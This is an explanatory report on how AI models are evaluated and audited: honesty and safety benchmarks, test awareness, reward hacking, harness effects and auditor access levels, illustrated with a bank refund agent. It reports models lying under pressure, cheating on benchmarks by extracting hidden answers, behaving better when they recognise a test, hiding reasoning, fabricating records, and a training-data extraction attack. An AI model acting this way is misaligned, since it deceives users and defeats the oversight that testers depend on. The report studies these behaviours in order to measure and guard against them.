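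Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. When they neither lied nor were openly honest, they were evasive or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous statement was true, its replies matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time, which supports the test's validity as a measure of lying.

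The scoring may explain part of the trend with size. A model with no consistent belief can't lie under the definition, and smaller models are more often inconsistent, so their honesty scores may be too high. A model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. The automatic grading agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases.

Much of the pressure to lie in MASK comes from instructions, and a model may lie because it is following them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of case, including one in which the deployer's instructions contain the facts but encourage the model to tell the user something else. The bank could create such a case by telling its agent to blame the card network for delays that the bank caused, and an agent that complied would be steerable but dishonest.

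MASK tests for false statements but not omissions, so it would miss an agent that leaves a failed payment out of its report. The published scores are for models released up to early 2025 and don't show how honest their successors are.

### Robustness to rewording

A model is robust to rewording if it handles a request equally well however the user phrases it. Testers write several versions of each request and compare the results. Rabanser and colleagues found that many recent agents do noticeably worse on reworded requests.

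The layout of a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting details such as spacing and separators, and the accuracy of Llama-2-13B on one task varied by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is now old, but a vendor that tests only one layout can't rule out the same problem in a newer model. Vendors should test several layouts and report the worst result as well as the average.

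The hard part is making sure the new wording means the same thing. "My parcel never came" and "my parcel hasn't come yet" are close paraphrases. But the bank's policy may allow a refund only for the first, so an agent may be right to treat them differently.

### Refusal of harmful requests

To test refusal, researchers ask a model for help with things like fraud or weapons and count how often it complies. They repeat the requests with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a single well-known jailbreak no longer separated the models well, because 11 of 22 refused every request. The study had to average the results of three jailbreaks to tell the models apart.

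A model can score as safe on these tests because it lacks the ability to do harm. AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, although it was among the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. Similarly, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a safety test may rate GPT-5 below GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

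As with refunds, testers should also count wrongful refusals. Good tests therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The bank's tests could include a fraud victim asking how card cloning works.

R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. It includes harmless cases, but its main measure, F1, handles them badly. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is correct 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models in the study, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

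### Equal treatment of groups

A system treats groups unequally if its answers depend on a person's age, sex or ethnicity when they shouldn't. In BBQ, a common test, the model is given a description of two people and a question that the description doesn't answer, such as which of them was involved with drugs. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. In Discrim-Eval, the model makes decisions, for example on a loan or an organ transplant, about applicants who differ only in age, sex or race. Anthropic introduced the test in 2023 and found that Claude 2 favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in certain settings.

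The bank can adapt the second method by sending the agent the same complaint under different names and comparing the approval rates. It should also vary the dialect and spelling, since many customers reveal more about themselves through their writing than through their names.

BBQ also has a version in which the description gives enough information to answer the question. This version mainly tests reading comprehension, but *Safetywashing* notes that developers, including Google DeepMind, have presented it as a measure of safety.

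Fairness is hard to measure because it has several reasonable definitions. Suppose valid claims are more common in one group of customers than in another. Mathematicians showed in 2016 that an imperfect system generally can't simultaneously give both groups the same rate of wrongly rejected claims, the same rate of wrongly accepted claims, and scores that mean the same thing for each group. The bank has to choose which of these matters most, and a vendor that advertises "no bias" should say which one it measured.

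### Protection of private data

A model can reveal personal information that it memorised in training. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used about $200 worth of queries to get ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data. In one method, they asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training data instead. OpenAI has since replaced the model they attacked.

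The refund agent is more likely to leak information that the bank gives it while it works, such as another customer's address. The bank can test for this by adding invented customers to a copy of its records, each with a unique account number, so that any of those numbers in the agent's output proves a leak. Testers then try to obtain the numbers through ordinary questions, false identities and prompt injection.

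If a bank tries to extract customer data from its AI agent and none comes out, it has learned only that those attempts failed. Giving the agent access to only one customer's records at a time is a stronger protection, because the agent can't reveal data it never receives.

### Combined test suites

Several groups have combined such tests into suites. DecodingTrust (2023) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary prompts but was easier to mislead with jailbreaks, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, using more than 30 datasets. It found that some were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. Both suites are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have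 replaced the ones tested and may have been trained on the published questions.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) introduced TrustGen, a test suite that keeps generating new questions so that memorising them helps a model less. One component gathers material, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies their wording and context. The suite covers seven dimensions of trustworthiness for language models, image generators and models that read both images and text. Because the questions change, scores from different months are harder to compare.

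The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades an AI system on how often it gives hazardous answers, partly by comparison with a reference system. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (*AILuminate*, 2025) describe it as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of the risk and reliability of AI products. MLCommons publishes safety grades for systems in English and French.

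A separate jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, measures how far those grades fall under attack. MLCommons reports that of the 39 systems tested, three got a safety grade of "Very Good" and none got "Excellent". Under attack, no system did better than "Good", and only four avoided a lower grade.

These results are of limited use to a buyer because MLCommons removed the systems' names. MLCommons warns that version 0.5 covers only English and single exchanges, and that its grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026 but still listed version 0.5 as a draft in June. AILuminate's tests for agents are still in development, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The bank therefore can't use an AILuminate grade to judge whether the agent pays the right refunds.

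### Why a single trust score misleads

Suppose a vendor tests two agents on three properties and averages the results:

| | Accuracy | Refusal of harmful requests | Protection of private data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 95 | 60 | 83.3 |
| Agent B | 83 | 83 | 84 | 83.3 |

The agents have the same mean, but the bank should reject Agent A because the refund agent handles account records all day. A company that writes advertisements from public material would probably prefer Agent A.

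A more complex formula would not fix this. The geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, gives 81.5 for Agent A and 83.3 for Agent B, a difference that most buyers would ignore. Weights can separate the agents further, but they reflect the priorities of whoever chose them, which may differ from the bank's. The percentages also aren't comparable across tests, because 60 on a hard privacy test could be the best score on the market while 95 on an easy refusal test could be the worst. The bank should set a minimum for each property it needs and compare only the agents that meet all of them.

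Even tests of the same general property can give different results. Wang and colleagues ranked 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents and got three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, while o3-mini recognised 97%. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so these differences don't make any of them wrong. But a model that a vendor calls "more trustworthy" because it leads one safety leaderboard might not lead another.

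### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, measured how common this is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They calculated the correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

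| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, unsettled questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
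| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. For instance, a vendor that advertises a more truthful model based on its TruthfulQA score may only have built a more knowledgeable one.

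A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, argued that newer models tend to be more capable and to get more safety training, so the correlation might reflect the history of the industry more than the benchmark itself. The commenter added that it could change if developers adopted new safety methods. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

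A high correlation with capability is not necessarily a problem for a buyer, because customers benefit when a model tells them fewer falsehoods, even if it does so because it knows more. But the bank should not count the same result as evidence of both capability and safety.

Wang and colleagues later checked models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had correlations of 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. Knowledge scores therefore predicted success at the customer-service tasks reasonably well but did not reliably predict safe behavior.

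This is consistent with *Safetywashing*, which also found that benchmarks of behaviour, as opposed to knowledge, often had low or negative correlations, but it is not a direct repeat because the benchmarks were different. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. With seven models, they saw a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). A vendor's chart comparing half a dozen competitors could easily show such a pattern by chance.

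### Reliance for a purpose

Suppose a bank and a hospital use the same model, and 2% of its answers at each contain a wrong figure. The bank has it draft 1,000 letters, which employees check before sending. If the employees catch half of the 20 errors, ten customers get a wrong figure, which the bank can correct with a second letter. The hospital has the model calculate 1,000 drug doses. If its staff also catch half of the errors, ten patients get the wrong dose, and some may die. The error rate is acceptable for the letters and unacceptable for the doses.

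The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sign stating how many people a lift can carry, where an overestimate is especially dangerous.

The hospital can use the penalty formula to turn such harms into a requirement. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). For a draft letter, *L* might be 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a dose, it might be 999, which gives 99.9%. The hospital would then need about 3,000 error-free trials on its own cases to show that the answers the model gives at that confidence are wrong less than once in 1,000. Until the hospital has those results, a pharmacist should work out each dose before seeing the model's answer.

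## Why can a good test result fail to hold in use?

Even if the hospital gets its 3,000 error-free trials, the model may do worse on the wards. It may have detected that it was being tested, or scored well through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The trials may have run the model with different surrounding software, the test may have been faulty, or the wards may include cases that the trials left out. All of these problems have affected published results. Most are failures of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects something other than what the tester meant to measure.

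### Models that recognise a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of this recognition in o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. They studied a stage of training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. According to the version of their post that OpenAI published, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. The training included no alignment tests. They suspect that thinking about how a grader works helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of task.

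These figures count only what the model writes in its reasoning. In one test that pushed o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of runs late in this stage to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

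Another method, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used with 12 models, is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Given one test transcript and one from real use, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models did so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

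Recognizing a test matters to a buyer only if it changes what the model does, and it can make the model behave better or worse. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative.

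OpenAI found the opposite effect in a study of six models in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models heeded warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in a safety test than in comparable programming work for real users. Test runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly identified the test as being about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, perhaps because it treated the warning as an attack. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

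Similarly, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of following instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries.

A tester therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed allowance for the model's awareness that it is being tested. The same is true of scores on honesty tests such as MASK. A model may lie less than it would to customers if it recognises the test, or more if it takes the scenario for harmless role-play.

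Developers do not always publish enough for readers to judge how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a grader found internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

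### Realistic scenarios and internal checks

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

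The researchers used the simulations to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

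Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, databases and other software. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of these tools. A second model, shown pairs of real and simulated runs, at first identified the real one nearly nine times in ten. It did no better than chance after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching program code and examples of past responses, material that outside testers rarely have.

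Testers with access to a model's activations can also look for the internal pattern associated with recognising a test and suppress it. In one set of tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recorded a misaligned behaviour rate of zero, which rose to about 8% after it suppressed such a pattern. This is evidence that the first rate was too low, but the second isn't necessarily the true rate, because suppressing the pattern also changes the model. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests a further difficulty: a model can hold several ideas about what a test is for, with different effects on its behaviour. Outsiders cannot use such methods on closed models, as Li and colleagues note.

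### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also score well by finding a loophole. NIST counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to know. In one case NIST cites, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking the site that hosted many of the answers lowered their performance by about 15%.

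METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

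| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts attempts that exploit loopholes as failures, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes had not existed. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider the estimate from any of these three methods robust.

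The refund agent could exploit a badly chosen measure in the same way. If the vendor counts a complaint as resolved when the customer doesn't write again within a week, the agent can raise its score by telling customers the decision is final.

Testers can catch much of this by reading transcripts, but transcripts can also mislead them. peralice at first thought that an automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its solutions looked honest. But the numbers in its code differed from the ones in its account. The bank's reviewers should likewise compare the agent's summary with the payment ledger. METR warns that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to hide it, so even clean transcripts would not show whether the behaviour had become rarer or was just hidden.

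### Harnesses that change the score

A *harness* is the software that runs a model through a test, including its prompts, tools and memory handling. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories by compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

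| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is nearly as large at maximum effort. With the better harness and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best result in the Standard harness by 34 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and enabling compaction had tripled that model's score.

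Many news reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets by using the developer's own features. Neither is the bank's software, so the bank has to test the agent in the harness it will run and repeat the test when that harness changes. A feature that helps in one task can do harm in another. Compaction improved Astra's score, but Summer Yue blamed compaction when OpenClaw lost her instruction and deleted her email.

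### Faulty tests and known answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. For each problem, the model must fix a real fault, and hidden tests check its code. The benchmark was a standard measure of programming ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

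OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem statement, and others checked for features that were not in it. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and nobody audited the other 362. A capable model working only from the problem statements might therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

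Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fix for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed prior knowledge, from the software's release notes, of a setting that the hidden tests required. Faulty tests lower scores and known answers raise them, so a small difference between two models on this benchmark is weak evidence of which one programs better.

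OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task would still have needed about ten points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

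The usual remedy is to have experts write new problems and keep them private. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check the problems for faults. Privacy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified about 99% of the transcripts from each of the two private test sets as tests.

### Conditions that the test left out

Small technical differences between a test and the real service can matter more than new kinds of request. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service,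 their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Longer sessions give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 steps, a five-step task fails about 0.5% of the time and a 500-step task about 39% of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long-running work after several incidents, and concluded that tests should match the length of real sessions. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. These tests help prevent repeat incidents, but they can't be written until a first incident has already affected someone.

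A model may also be used in a new language or with a new tool for which there is no test data. Several agents working together can pass errors or forbidden information to one another, much as later agents in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise picked up an earlier agent's accounts. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

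The tester's identity can be one difference between testing and use. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher, for instance reporting less confidence in their own behaviour. A model could infer this from the user's email address, which programming agents often receive automatically. The effects were small on average, and an evaluator can avoid some of them by testing through an ordinary customer account.

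### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use avoids the need to make a test realistic. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, which is why Williams and colleagues apply the same graders before and after release. The forecast made before release gives the developer a chance to hold back a bad model, and the count of problems after release shows how far to trust the next forecast.

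The developer's monitoring may not cover a particular customer's use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, API conversations and any chat with an attached file. The refund agent works through an API and reads attachments, so the bank can learn little about the agent from their reported rates and has to sample its own cases.

Monitoring also detects only what the graders can recognise. OpenAI uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour that routine checks miss. According to Infobae, these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such searches do not show how often the problems occur in real use. OpenAI considers the combination of fixed tests, monitoring and these searches stronger than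 any one of them alone.

### What a good result can still rule out

Evaluators disagree about how much weight to give a good test result. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. Yet he sees "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, still considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety.

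Although METR rejected its own measurements, it does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It bases this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress, so the judgement is only as reliable as that evidence.

A negative finding is more useful when it specifies what the testers looked for, where they looked, and how common the problem would have to be for them to notice it. Before examining real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit after release found none. This is good evidence against a new failure that is both common and recognisable to their graders, but it doesn't rule out rarer ones. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have almost 3,000 cases a day and still be below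 the threshold. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The sceptics are right about claims that extend a result to new tools, longer sessions or a new model. Their objection is much weaker against the bank's figure of 0.1%, because the bank drew its 3,400 requests from the agent's normal work, so there was no test for the agent to detect. It is weaker still against the €100 ceiling, because the payment software enforces that limit even if the model behaves differently when it is being watched.

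## What can an auditor establish with a given level of access?

The bank's auditor can read the code that enforces the €100 ceiling and confirm that it blocks larger payments. But the bank only rents the model, so the auditor can send it messages and read the replies, but can't look inside it. The developer could let an auditor see much more. Two audits of the same model can therefore establish very different things, and a reader needs to know what access each auditor had to interpret the results.

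### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access by what they let an auditor do:

- With *black-box* access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. This is enough for standard test sets, attacks that people write by hand, and automated attacks that search by trial and error.
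- With *grey-box* access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Attack software can use these probabilities to tell whether a failed attempt came close.
- With *white-box* access, the auditor sees everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and can train it further. The auditor can also calculate *gradients*, which indicate how to change an input to make a particular output more likely.
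- With *outside-the-box* access, the auditor gets material about the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

The paper's main argument is that a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that no others exist. This is a strong objection to claims about failures that are rare or caused by attackers, because random questions seldom include the inputs that trigger them. It is a weaker objection to the bank's test of 3,400 random complaints, because estimating a failure rate for similar complaints doesn't require showing that failures never happen.

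Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access using the example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only look for signs of flattery in the model's answers. A white-box auditor can also train a simple program to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program can't do it, the model probably isn't using that information. This evidence is imperfect because the program may have missed a complicated pattern, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are an active area of research.

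White-box access also lets an auditor find out what a model is able to do when it no longer refuses, because further training on a few harmful examples can undo much of its safety training. With black-box access alone, the auditor may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute could test the models' own restraint in its hacking exercises because the developers' filters were off.

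*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box testing. This method works on every kind of AI system and produces evidence about the particular system under audit. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Still, a black-box test of the complete refund agent covers the filters, instructions and tools that a study of the weights would leave out.

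Later work gives each side some support. By suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which required internal access, Anthropic found misbehaviour that its ordinary tests had missed. For other tasks, black-box methods have caught up. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects small changes to a model from its outputs alone, about as accurately as the best grey-box methods.

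### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier models. Each level combines a kind of access with the time and methods needed to use it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
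| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, including its written reasoning and word probabilities; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some internals of the main systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; records of incidents and decisions; staff interviews | Full internals of all models; all training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
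| Methods | Private tests; a limited number of attacks; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance | Constant automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Carelessness; practice that departs from policy; selective reporting of results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
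| Cannot detect | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; practice that departs from documentation; concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supplies | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Records of computing use confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company obeyed limits on dangerous further training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
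| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027, with investment | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how good the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

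Papers use different names for the same kind of access. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access, although it includes word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box. A bank that reads "black-box audit" in a vendor's brochure should ask exactly what the auditor could see.

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. For example, the auditor cannot check a claim that the company has no other version of the model with fewer safeguards. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

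### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an accurate finding about one part can lead to a false conclusion about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four kinds:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-known system and misses a riskier one. The OpenAI model that reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions was an internal research model, so an audit of GPT-6 Astra alone would have missed it.
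- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but its instructions, filters or tools change after the audit. If the bank gives the refund agent a new tool for waiving fees, the earlier results don't cover it.
- **Unsafe combinations of safe parts.** An agent that asks for permission and a mailbox that replies automatically are each harmless, but together they can produce an unauthorised refund.
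- **Mismatched security.** A company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights exposed elsewhere. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

To avoid these errors, the auditor has to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety.

A buyer can easily make the reverse mistake of assuming that a favourable audit of the developer covers the refund agent, even though the bank wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools. Brundage and colleagues' scheme excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, and they expect separate checks for particular uses. They also argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. That condition is reasonable for claims about what the agent tells customers,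 but too strict for the payment ceiling, which works the same way whatever model the bank uses.

### Claims that each level can support

Brundage and colleagues mostly discuss dangerous capabilities and company practices. Their descriptions of the levels also suggest how much access an auditor would need to check more ordinary claims about a commercial model:

| Claim | Lowest suitable level | Reason |
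|---|---|---|
| Letters keep to the requested length | AAL-1 | The auditor needs only the outputs |
| The agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of a stated set of tasks | AAL-1 | The auditor can run the tasks with filters on and off |
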